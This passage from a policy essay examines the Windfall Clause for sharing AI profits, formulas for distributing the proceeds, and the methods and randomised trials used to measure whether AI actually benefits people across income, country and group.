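The total owed also depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. One company earning 2% of gross world product would owe 0.209% of it, but two earning 1% each would owe 0.018% between them, and twenty earning 0.1% each would owe nothing. This suits O'Keefe and colleagues' main worry, that wealth would concentrate in a few companies. Someone who thinks everyone deserves a share of AI's gains would want a payment in all three cases, since splitting the profits among twenty companies does not make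 a farmer in Chad any better off.

### Why a company might sign

Signing would cost a company little today and could earn it goodwill from customers and governments. It might also help with hiring: O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than companies with a poor one, though such companies may differ in other ways. A company that expected enormous profits might also prefer a gift it had designed to being taxed or nationalised. Union Minière, a mining company that made huge profits in the Belgian Congo by selling uranium for the atomic bomb, also feared nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare, but the governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

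Directors also have to show that signing is in the company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts should judge this by the clause's expected cost at the time of signing. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when gross world product might be $268 trillion. If it did earn that much, the clause would cost it about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year and weighted by the 1% chance, the cost today would be about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash.

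The result depends on how distant and unlikely the windfall is. If the same company had a 10% chance of reaching those profits in ten years, the same method would give an expected cost of about $170 billion, which no board could treat as a modest charitable gift. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised the problem and called the project time-sensitive. The companies that matter most will be the least willing to sign once they expect the profits, and those that sign readily may be the ones that never expect to pay.

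### Ways the promise could fail

A signatory could try to avoid paying by moving its profits into a subsidiary, but the contract could cover the whole corporate group. It could try to pay the money to shareholders first, but the law requires a company to allow for its debts before it pays dividends. It could also sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the sale price would count as profit. If shareholders would keep a third of the value whether or not the company sold the AI, they would lose money by selling it for less than its full value.

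This answer covers things a company owns, but an AI company also depends on people who can leave. Researchers who expected a windfall could quit, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, and start a new company that had never signed the agreement. They would take much of their knowledge with them.

A company can also have great wealth but little profit. Anthropic would owe nothing under the clause on its results for the first nine months of 2026, because it made an operating loss. Spending on chips and research may be good business, but it reduces profit and so delays the payment, perhaps for decades. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the clause could depend on a company's stock-market value instead. Companies would find it harder to hold down their market value without angering shareholders, but they might then owe money in a year when they made no profit.

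Enforcement is a deeper worry, because any company that owed large sums would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It could outspend anyone who sued it, or put pressure on lawmakers and judges. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the signatory pay the other side's legal fees, and giving the organisation that distributes the money both a stake in the company and the use of any AI that would help the company in court. The stake seems the most useful of these, since the distributor would already hold it when a dispute began, but shareholders also rely on courts to enforce their rights.

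The clause could also help companies that don't sign it to outcompete those that do, because an investor choosing between two similar companies would prefer the one that could keep all its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues propose paying in shares instead of cash. A company that signs could then still raise money by selling new investors a class of shares that gets paid before the donated ones. O'Keefe and colleagues also say that if a clause unavoidably created perverse incentives, it might not be worth pursuing.

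Governments could avoid several of these problems by taxing the windfall, because they can compel every company in their territory to pay. But they tend to spend the money on their own citizens, so a higher American tax on Alphabet would mainly help Americans. O'Keefe and colleagues want the clause to pay out globally. They would accept a broadly legitimate global tax instead, but consider one politically unrealistic for now.

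### Whether rivals would join

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used a mathematical model to study whether competing companies would sign. It builds on an earlier model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues, which works as follows:

1. Each company has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is c − s, and the company with the highest score wins.
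2. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster. If there is a disaster, every company gets nothing.
3. "Enmity", e, is how bad a company thinks it would be for a rival to win, compared with a disaster. At e = 1 the two are equally bad, and at e = 0 the company doesn't mind who wins.
4. If the companies know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses safety of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the runner-up.

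The leader can give up some of its lead to improve safety. If it gives up too much, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety, and is more willing to do so when it hates losing. Bova and colleagues add a pledge, τ, the share of the prize that the winner must donate, and a number d between 0 and 1 for how much the companies dislike the causes that receive it. The pledge multiplies enmity, or how much a company hates losing, by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). Losing hurts less because part of the prize goes to something the loser also values.

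A hypothetical race with enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 and d of 0.2 illustrates the size of the effect. A payoff of 1 means winning the whole prize with no risk of disaster.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 27% | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 79% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.67 |

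Both companies gain from the larger pledges, even the winner, because a smaller share of a prize that survives is worth more than all of a prize that a disaster will probably destroy. The table also shows that a pledge of a tenth would achieve little, and the 2020 rates require roughly that much of a company earning 2% of gross world product. To make this race safe, a clause would have to require far more than the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketched to share wealth.

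Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by joining, gain most when the race is most dangerous, and seldom want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. This is more hopeful than O'Keefe and colleagues' warning that a company near a windfall will refuse to join, because Bova and colleagues count the lower risk of disaster as well as what the company would have to pay. A leading company that doubted there was much danger would consider only the payment and refuse, as O'Keefe and colleagues expect.

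The model makes the coordination problem look easier than it is. In the version that Bova and colleagues describe, the clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed. This protects signatories from rivals who refuse, but it also lets a single company block the agreement, and a company whose government had told it to win could do so. The model also assumes that the winner will pay, which critics of the clause doubt.

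There is also a conflict over who chooses the causes. Companies are more likely to sign if they like where the money goes, which is a reason to let them choose. A company might be happy to fund AI research at Stanford, but much less happy if a global vote sent the money to governments it disliked. However, O'Keefe and colleagues think everyone should have some voice in how the money is used, because the clause is supposed to benefit everyone.

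### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three ways to distribute the proceeds, one of them a "Windfall Trust", and the Future of Life Institute later backed a project with the same name. A trust is a natural choice because trustees must use its assets for the purpose or people it names, and courts can remove them if they don't. If the trust named people everywhere as beneficiaries and let them bring legal challenges, a villager in Chad could take the trustees to court, which she can't do under Anthropic's trust. The trustees would still need a rule for dividing the money, such as equal shares per state or equal shares per person.

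Suppose a trust has $10 million to divide between two states. The small state has 1 million people with an average income of $1,000 a year, and the large one has 9 million people with an average income of $4,000. If each state gets $5 million, that is $5 per person in the small state and about 56 cents per person in the large one. Dividing the money equally among all 10 million people would give each person $1.

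Governments have reasons to prefer equal shares per state. States are equal in international law, and a small one may see no point in joining a scheme that gives it almost nothing. But under that rule a person's share depends on where borders are drawn. If the large state split into nine states of a million people each, its people would receive nine-tenths of the money instead of half, though nobody's needs had changed. Equal shares per state can also favour the rich. If the small state were the one with the $4,000 income, its people would still get $5 each, while people in the poorer large state would get 56 cents. The per-person rule is the better starting point for a promise to benefit all of humanity in the strict sense.

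### The seabed formula

Diplomats have already tried to put numbers on a very similar promise. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declares the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, to be the common heritage of mankind. Mining them must be "for the benefit of mankind as a whole", with particular consideration for developing countries. The Convention created the International Seabed Authority and requires it to share the financial benefits equitably.

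The Authority's finance committee has considered formulas that combine population and income. In essence, they give each state a score and divide the money in proportion to the scores:

score = p / y^η

Here p is the state's population, y is its average income per person and η (eta) is how much weight to give to being poor. When η is 0, income doesn't matter and the result is equal shares per person. When η is 1, each person's payment is inversely proportional to the average income in their country, so someone in a country with a quarter of the income gets four times as much. It does the same job as ε in Atkinson's measure of inequality. For the two states above, the results are:

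| Rule | Small, poorer state | Large, richer state | Per person in the small state | Per person in the large state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per state | $5.00 million | $5.00 million | $5.00 | $0.56 |
| η = 0 (equal shares per person) | $1.00 million | $9.00 million | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| η = 0.5 | $1.82 million | $8.18 million | $1.82 | $0.91 |
| η = 1 | $3.08 million | $6.92 million | $3.08 | $0.77 |
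| η = 2 | $6.40 million | $3.60 million | $6.40 | $0.40 |

Raising η from 0 to 2 moves more than half of the money from one state to the other. If the two states' incomes were swapped, making the small state richer, η = 1 would give 27 cents to each person there and $1.08 to each person in the large state. Unlike equal shares per state, the formula always gives more per head to the poorer country. But because it uses national averages, it counts a millionaire in the poorer state as poor but not a homeless person in the richer one. The money also goes to governments, and the formula doesn't make them pass it on.

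The Authority has issued contracts to explore the seabed, but no company has begun commercial mining under its rules, so it has collected no royalties to share. Its members have spent years negotiating the terms for mining, including how much companies should pay and how to protect marine life.

Even successful mining might produce very little for each person. If the Authority had $100 million a year to share, that would be about 1 cent for everyone on Earth, or under $600,000 for each of its roughly 170 members. Sending such small sums to individuals could cost more than the payments were worth, so the Authority has also considered putting the money into a common fund, which could pay for projects such as marine research and training for scientists from developing countries. A Windfall Trust with Alphabet's and Nvidia's 8 cents per person would face the same problem. It could reasonably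 spend the money on a few shared projects until it could make payments large enough to matter to a household.

O'Keefe and colleagues hope that people can settle such questions more calmly before anyone is rich from AI. The seabed negotiations support this hope in part, since officials could compare formulas without knowing exactly how much each government stood to gain. But they also show that decades of preparation don't guarantee an agreement. AI profits may arrive before states agree on a formula, and states would then choose η when they could already see their own shares.

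## Choosing what to measure

A Windfall Trust could report exactly how much money it had sent to each country without knowing whether anyone was better off. Evaluators use the term "results chain" for the stages that money, or the AI it pays for, must pass through to benefit people. For AI, the chain has five links: spending, access, use, outcomes and the distribution of those outcomes.

Suppose a government pays $500,000 for an AI maths tutor in a district with 10,000 pupils. Of these, 6,000 have a device and an internet connection, 2,000 open the tutor in a typical week, and 600 learn more maths than they would have without it. Of the 600, 500 come from the richer half of families. The government could truthfully announce a $500,000 programme that reaches 6,000 children. A parent in the poorer half would care more that only 100 children from that half learned more maths because of it.

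Public claims about AI usually concern the early links, such as investment, access and use. Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that companies worldwide invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, up about 130% in a year. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. Figures on use come out every quarter, but nobody publishes a comparable count of the people whom AI has made healthier or richer.

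People tend to measure the use of AI rather than its effects on people's lives, partly because use costs less to measure. A company's servers record use automatically, whereas somebody has to visit schools to find out whether children can do fractions. Use also rises within months and has an obvious cause, while child mortality changes slowly and for many reasons. Access and use are still worth measuring, because a village without electricity can't gain much from a chatbot. These measures can disprove a claim of universal benefit more easily than they can support one.

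### Users and adoption by country

Microsoft publishes the broadest figures on use, which estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as ChatGPT, during a given period. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026) gives the results for the second quarter of 2026. The earlier figures come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), and from Exame's *17,8% do mundo já usa IA no trabalho* (2026).

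| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South as widening, which is true in percentage points. The ratio between the two rates has barely moved, because use grew by about a quarter in both groups. By these figures, about two-thirds of all users live in the Global South, since roughly four in five working-age people live there.

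*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft produces the estimates. Microsoft can see visits to AI sites from Windows computers whose owners share diagnostic data. Its researchers multiply the share of those people who use AI by a factor for how common computers are in the country, then scale up for phones using the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic.

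Suppose 30% of a country's Windows users use AI and the computer factor is 0.4. Then 12% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If the phone ratio is 1.5, 18% use it on a phone. Some people do both, so Misra and colleagues add the two shares and subtract their product, about 2%, to get 28%. This assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. If two-thirds of the people who use AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the true figure would be 22%. The researchers acknowledge that their method may overestimate slightly.

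The estimates are weakest for the poorest countries. The computer factor never falls below 0.1, however few people own a computer. Where Microsoft has too little data, it gives a group of neighbouring countries the same figure, so Chad, Cameroon, the Central African Republic and both Congos all had 7.04% in 2025. Dividing that by the small share of Chadians who are online would mean that 51% of Chadian internet users use AI, compared with 45% in France. The regional figure is probably too high for Chad.

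How a measure defines AI use matters as much as the data behind it. In Brazil, Exame reports, Microsoft counted 19.1% of working-age people as AI users in early 2026, while 32% of internet users and 17.5% of companies reported using AI in 2025. Exame's article on the AI Index repeats a claim that generative AI has reached about 53% of the world's population. It also puts use at 28.3% in the United States and 64% in the United Arab Emirates, one of the highest rates anywhere, so the 53% almost certainly comes from a different kind of count. Microsoft's count still omits some newer services. According to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, Microsoft's next report will cover more, which should raise China's figure in particular, so part of the next increase will come from better counting.

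The Anthropic AI Usage Index is a narrower measure. It compares a country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Tarre (2026) reports in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* that Australia later ranked first with a score above 6. Anthropic also found that a 1% higher GDP per head went with a 0.7% higher score, so a country with twice the GDP per head would typically score about 1.6 times as high.

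The index doesn't cover other companies' chatbots, and it measures use rather than the number of users, so a few programmers who work with Claude all day can outweigh many occasional users. Its scores are also relative, so if every country doubled its use, no score would change. The index is therefore useful for studying inequality, but it can't show whether humanity as a whole is gaining.

Neither measure shows what people get out of AI. Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* reports that, in Microsoft's data on its Copilot assistant, homework's share of use in the Global South is about 32% above the world average, while shopping research's share in the North is about 17% above it. Anthropic (2026) has begun to estimate how often Claude succeeds at a task and whether the task is for work, education or personal life. These estimates come closer to measuring outcomes,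 but a conversation can look successful even if its advice fails a week later.

### What people would accept to give it up

Consumer surplus is what people gain from a product beyond what they pay for it. It is a natural measure for free chatbots, which contribute little to GDP because GDP records what people spend. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated it for the United States as follows:

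1. They asked users whether they would go without ChatGPT and all similar AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person received a single offer, which the researchers drew at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.
2. They fitted a curve showing what share of users would refuse each amount.
3. From the curve they calculated the median value, at which half of users would accept, and the mean, which is the area under the curve up to $500. In March 2026 the median was $11.48 and the mean $124.50.
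4. They multiplied the mean by about 115 million adult users and by 12 months, which gave $172 billion a year.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total value to users at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The estimate is based on how much money people would accept to give up the tools, rather than how much they would pay for them, because users already have them. Value per user fell slightly after March, so the latest growth came from having more users.

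The mean is almost eleven times the median because a small group values AI very highly. About 12% of people refused even $500. The calculation counts each of them at $500, so they account for roughly half of the mean. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the true total could be higher, since some of these people would have wanted more than $500. Collis reported in an earlier round that 44% of users would give up AI for a month for one dollar. The total could therefore be $172 billion even if the typical user gains very little.

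The survey covers only American users, who were answering a hypothetical question online. It leaves out harm to people who don't use AI and, as the researchers acknowledge, effects such as addiction and lost expertise. Adding up similar surveys worldwide would also treat a dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor people, which is equivalent to setting ε to 0 in Atkinson's formula. A teacher in Malawi who earns $100 a month might accept $20 to give up a tool that an American would want $200 to give up, even if it did more for her.

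A product can produce a large surplus even if its users would prefer that it didn't exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported in 2023 that American students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for a month while everyone else stayed on, but would have paid about $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Some students seem to have used the app mainly to avoid missing out. The same could be true of pupils who use a chatbot because their classmates do, and asking them only about giving it up alone wouldn't reveal this.

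### Income, health and life satisfaction

Several established indicators measure outcomes regardless of what caused them. The figures below come from the World Bank, the International Labour Organization, the Global Burden of Disease study, the World Happiness Report and the UN's reports on human development and the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs).

| Indicator | Definition | Recent figure |
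|---|---|---|
| Extreme poverty | People living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices | About 800 million in 2025, a tenth of the world |
| Labour share | Share of all income that people earn by working | A little over 52% in 2024 |
| DALYs | Disability-adjusted life years: years of healthy life lost to illness or early death | 2.80 billion in 2023 |
| Life satisfaction | Average answer on a scale from 0 to 10 | From 1.4 in Afghanistan to 7.7 in Finland, 2022 to 2024 |
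| Human Development Index (HDI) | Combined score from 0 to 1 for length of life, schooling and income | 0.756 for the world in 2023 |
| SDG indicators | More than 230 separate statistics for the 17 goals | In 2025, 35% of the targets with enough data were on track or making moderate progress |

Statisticians estimate income mainly by interviewing households, and many poor countries do so only every few years. Income reflects AI's effects on pay and prices, but not the benefit of a free service that saves someone a day's walk to a clinic. Wages deserve separate attention because most people live on them. If AI raised company profits by 20% and left wages unchanged, average income would rise while most households' incomes stayed the same. This would show up as a falling labour share. But the labour share can also rise in a recession, when profits fall faster than pay, so it should be reported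 alongside the level of wages.

A DALY count adds up the losses from death and illness. A death counts as the number of further years the person could have expected to live according to a standard table. An illness counts as the number of years someone lives with it, multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). If the table gives a 40-year-old another 48 years, her death counts as 48 DALYs. Ten years of blindness, with a weight of about 0.19, count as 1.9. Researchers derived the weights by asking people to compare descriptions of illnesses.

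DALYs let a health ministry compare an AI tool that detects tuberculosis with one that treats depression. They measure only health, and they give blindness the same weight in a city with good public transport as in a village without roads, where it limits people far more. Total DALYs can also rise while health improves. They rose by about 6% between 2010 and 2023 because the world's population grew and aged, but the rate adjusted for both fell by about 13%. A company that promised to cut total DALYs could therefore miss its target even if its medicines worked.

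In life satisfaction surveys, people rate their own lives. In the Gallup World Poll, which the World Happiness Report uses, respondents imagine a ladder with the best possible life at step 10 and the worst at step 0, and say which step they are on. A WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year, is a change of one step for one person for one year. A programme that raises 1,000 people by 0.3 of a step for two years produces 600 WELLBYs. The UK Treasury has suggested valuing each at about £13,000 in 2019 prices, which would make the programme worth about £7.8 million.

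The WELLBY can in principle include anything that matters to people, from pain to loneliness. But people who expect little may report high satisfaction, and it is unclear whether a 6 means the same thing in Japanese as in Spanish. Ordinary surveys are also too small to detect small changes in average satisfaction. Gallup interviews about 1,000 people per country each year. If answers typically differ from the average by about two points, the survey average is accurate only to within about 0.12 points. An AI tool that raised a tenth of the population by half a point would move the average by 0.05 points, too little for the survey to detect.

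The HDI is the geometric mean of three scores, which for the world in 2023 were 0.82 for life expectancy, 0.65 for schooling and 0.80 for income. Income is scored on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the income of a poor or middle-income country adds about 0.10 to its income score. Adding a year to everyone's life would raise the world's HDI only from 0.756 to about 0.760. The schooling score counts years of schooling, not what pupils learn, so an AI tutor that doubled how much maths children learned would leave this year's HDI unchanged.

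The SDG indicators would capture some of that progress, because one of them is the share of children who reach a minimum level in reading and maths. Others cover hunger, deaths in childbirth and internet access. They are the obvious choice for anyone who accepts the UN AI Advisory Body's statement that AI's help with the goals is a key measure of success. Governments have also already agreed on them, so a company doesn't have to invent its own. But many countries lack recent data for many of the indicators, and the goals expire in 2030. The indicators also don't separate AI's contribution from that of vaccines, roads or peace, which requires comparing outcomes with what would have happened without AI.

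### Testing weekly users as a measure of benefit

Construct validity is the degree to which a number tracks what people use it to represent. Psychologists developed the idea for things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, and benefit is similar. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. If OpenAI presented that number as a measure of benefit to humanity, its construct validity would depend on how closely weekly use tracks benefit.

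The number of users leaves out people who gain without using ChatGPT, such as a patient whose doctor uses it to spot a rare disease. These people may eventually outnumber the users, because most of the good from a general-purpose technology comes indirectly. The count also leaves out people who lose, such as a translator left without work.

Several things besides benefit can raise the number. An employer may require staff to use the chatbot, a student may use it to avoid learning, and one person may have two accounts. The company could also attract visits by sending more notifications. A person who opens the app once to ask for a joke counts as much as one who uses it to understand a court summons.

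Another check is to compare the number with a different measure of the same thing. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the estimated number of American AI users rose by about 17% and the value each placed on AI rose by 27%. From March to July 2026, users rose again but the value per user slipped. The comparison also shows how much people differ. In the round that Collis reported, the count of users treated those who would have taken a dollar the same as the 12% who would have refused $400.

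The most serious problem is that the number of weekly users can rise because people are worse off. After a rural clinic closes, its former patients may turn to a chatbot, and someone whose friends stop calling may spend her evenings with an AI companion. Both changes would look like progress to a reader who knew only the number of users, because that number can also rise when people find something better than they had before.

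The number of weekly users is therefore a reasonable measure of use but a poor measure of benefit. A company could measure benefit better, at fairly low cost, by asking a random sample of users what they were trying to do, then asking them a month later whether they had managed it and what they would have done without the chatbot. The survey would miss non-users, and some people would misremember.

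### What an average hides

An average can improve while a large group does worse. Plan D, for example, raised average income but cut the second-poorest group's income. The same may already be happening in the labour market. Exame reports that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by almost 20%, while overall employment data don't yet show large losses. Whatever the cause, the fall can't be seen in total employment alone.

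Disaggregation means reporting an indicator separately for each group instead of as one average. The most useful divisions for checking a promise to benefit everyone are usually income, sex, language and region, and each needs data that AI companies don't automatically have.

- **Income.** Usage logs rarely record it. A company can ask users, link their location to average local income, or rely on household surveys, which seldom ask about AI. Local averages would hide a cleaner who lives in a rich district.
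- **Sex.** Companies can ask or guess from names, and guesses work badly across cultures. In many households a wife and husband share a phone, so one account may represent two people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a median value about $9 a month higher among men than among otherwise similar women, a difference that a count of users would not show.
- **Language.** Companies know which language people type, but not which one they would prefer. A Yoruba speaker who writes in English because the model handles it better looks like an English speaker.
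- **Region.** National figures hide the difference between a capital and its countryside, and location data are often wrong for people who use private networks.

Microsoft reports lower AI adoption in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. The evidence is weaker for Malawi, because the data that Misra and colleagues published give it the same regional estimate as Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique. A shared estimate can't show the effect of Malawi's own languages. Laos has its own estimate, of about 6%.

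Official statistics have the opposite gap. Under one SDG target, data should be broken down by income, gender, age, race, ethnicity, migratory status, disability and location, but each country decides whether to include other characteristics, such as language.

Disaggregation also requires many more interviews. To estimate a usage rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points, a survey needs about 380 people in each group. Five income groups, two sexes, four languages and six regions make 240 combinations, which would require about 92,000 interviews. Reporting results separately by income, sex, language and region would require only about 2,300, if the groups within each category were of similar size. But it would not show how poor rural women who speak a minority language are doing, and they may be the people a universal promise is most likely to miss. A sensible compromise is to choose a few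 such combinations in advance and interview extra people in them.

### People missing from the data

Current data on AI usage cover some people poorly and leave others out. Misra and colleagues exclude everyone under 15 or over 64, partly because older people use AI less. That may suit a measure of adoption, but it leaves out school pupils and the patients who might gain most from better medicine. Misra and colleagues warn that their data are thin for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. In parts of Europe, so few people share diagnostic data that the researchers blend a country's result with the world average. They report countries with fewer than two million people only as part of regional groups, where such groups exist.

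Microsoft's figures don't distinguish people without internet access from other non-users. Among the economies with their own estimates, Misra and colleagues looked at the 15 with the lowest internet access. On average, only 9% of working-age people there used AI, but 23% of those online did, compared with 20% in other countries. They conclude that the main obstacle is access, not lack of interest. This is probably right in part, but the first people online in a poor country tend to be richer, younger and better educated than the rest. As Misra and colleagues acknowledge, the rate might be much lower in a newly connected remote village.

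The largest omission may be people who don't use AI but are affected by it. Someone whose bank used a model to refuse her loan doesn't appear in any count of chatbot users, and neither does a farmer who heard an AI weather forecast on the radio. Household surveys could include them by asking about loans, harvests and health as well as AI.

A company or government's choice of indicators depends on what it considers a benefit. The table lists indicators that fit each of the four accounts of well-being.

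| Account of well-being | Indicators that fit | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant experience | Surveys of how people felt yesterday; DALYs for illnesses that cause pain; WELLBYs as a rough substitute | Life satisfaction is a judgement about one's life, which can differ from how the day felt |
| Satisfied preferences | Consumer surplus; income adjusted for prices; life satisfaction | Choices may come from habit, low expectations or pressure to keep up, and richer people's preferences count for more in money |
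| A list of goods | DALYs for health; children's reading and maths levels for knowledge; surveys of close friendships | Somebody has to choose the list, and few countries measure friendship regularly |
| Capabilities | HDI; SDG indicators by income, sex, language and region; the share of people who could see a nurse within a day if they needed one | Most statistics record what people did, and seldom which options they had |

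## Finding out whether AI caused the gain, and for whom

Even a good indicator doesn't show what caused a change. After a ministry buys an AI tool, more sick children might see a nurse within a day. The tool may have caused the improvement, or the ministry may have hired more nurses that year. Crediting AI with the gain requires estimating what would have happened if the ministry had not bought the tool, and there are several possible alternatives to compare against.

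### Four baselines for the same facts

Suppose a health ministry spends $2 million on an AI tool that helps clinic staff recognise pneumonia in children. Pneumonia killed 1,000 children in the region the year before and kills 900 in the tool's first year. Deaths had already been falling by 40 a year. A new vaccine also arrived that year, and similar regions that had the vaccine but not the tool saw a fall of 80. The ministry's doctors estimate that spending the $2 million on oxygen equipment instead would have brought deaths down to 880.

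| Baseline | Deaths under the baseline | Verdict on the tool | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past | 1,000 | 100 fewer deaths | Did things get better? |
| The present trend | 960 | 60 fewer deaths | Did they get better faster than before? |
| A world without the tool | 920 | 20 fewer deaths | Did the tool cause an improvement? |
| The best alternative use of the money | 880 | 20 more deaths | Was the tool the right thing to buy? |

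All four verdicts are correct, but a company that compares with last year can claim five times as many lives as its tool saved. A ministry deciding whether to renew the contract needs the last two rows. These are the hardest to fill in because they depend on what would have happened in the region without the tool or with the oxygen, which nobody observed.

The last row also depends on who paid for the tool. If the company donated it and would have given nothing else, the ministry gave up nothing to get it, and 20 fewer deaths is the fair measure of its benefit. A critic could still ask the company why it gave software instead of $2 million.

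"A world without the tool" is ambiguous too. If a rival would have sold the ministry a similar product, this company may have prevented almost none of the 20 deaths that AI in general prevented. Anyone who excuses a developer's risks because competitors would have taken them anyway should discount its benefits in the same way.

### What random assignment shows

Every patient has two possible outcomes, one with the tool and one without it, and nobody can see both. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a Kenyan clinician named Njeri, who referred a child to a specialist after an AI tool checked her notes. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and Njeri believes she would have sent the child home on any other day. She may well be right, but she can only estimate what she would have done without the tool.

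A randomised trial solves this problem for groups. If a computer randomly decides who gets the tool, the two groups will tend to be alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The average outcome in the group without the tool (the control group) then shows roughly what would have happened to the other group without it, so the difference between the averages is roughly the tool's average effect. Chance can still make the groups differ, but less so as they get larger. Researchers usually compare everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who wasn't, because people who choose to use it may be keener or better educated than those who don't.

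An average gain can hide harm to some people. Suppose that in a trial, 50% of pupils pass an exam without an AI tutor and 60% pass with one. The tutor may have helped 10% of pupils and harmed nobody. Or it could have helped 50% to pass who would otherwise have failed, and caused 40% to fail who would otherwise have passed. The trial can't show which of these happened, or whether it was something in between. Researchers can compare the effects on groups they could identify beforehand, such as weak and strong pupils. They should name those groups before seeing the results, because someone who tries 20 ways of dividing people will often find a large difference by chance.

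*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials at a university, says that experiments on generative AI in education have focused on averages and left open which students gain.

### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses in which some gained and others lost, for an average effect of about zero. Half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp. The other half received guides to running a business, which they seem to have ignored, since only one person in the study later mentioned a guide. The researchers then surveyed revenue and profits for two months.

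On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. The estimate was 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ), with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But owners who had been performing above the median beforehand gained about 15%, and those below it lost about 8%. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the loss is nearly 10%. The evidence for the loss is firmer, because the interval for the gain just includes zero. Otis and colleagues had registered the comparison in advance, so they probably didn't find the pattern by searching.

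Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, on average about two dozen suggestions each, but they used it differently. Weaker owners with the assistant were more likely than those without it to cut prices or buy advertising. Stronger owners picked changes that suited their business, such as a new detergent for a car wash or another source of power during blackouts. This explanation is less certain than the numbers because it comes from analysing what owners wrote afterwards. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues had instead blamed the harder tasks that weaker owners sought help with.

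*Verified, not generated* calls the work of telling good AI output from bad the "judgement burden". It predicts that AI study support will help stronger students most when students do this work themselves, and that weaker students will gain more if a tutor checks the material first. David Holtz, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, similarly suggests in an article from Columbia Business School that human coaches could help fill the gap. He thinks the experiment is "a few tweaks away" from something likely to be good for the overwhelming majority, but the trial did not test a programme with those changes.

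The sample was also far from typical of poor Kenyans. Otis and colleagues recruited through Facebook advertisements, and the median owner was 26 and had a college degree. If the lower-performing owners in this group had trouble choosing among suggestions, owners with less schooling might have more trouble.

### Tutoring and learning

The results for pupils are better. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, tested an after-school English programme in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils of about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, for up to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept pupils on task. Pupils who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, AI and digital skills, 0.24 higher on its English part and 0.21 higher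 on the school's own English exam. The median effect in education trials in low- and middle-income countries is about 0.10 standard deviations.

The main weakness is that many pupils never took the final test. Of the 657 who won a place, 64% took it, compared with 50% of the 671 who didn't win one. De Simone and colleagues checked whether this difference could explain the result by removing the extra test-takers under the least favourable assumption, and the effect stayed positive. The effect also depends heavily on the largest school. Without that school, it falls to 0.16 and is barely distinguishable from zero.

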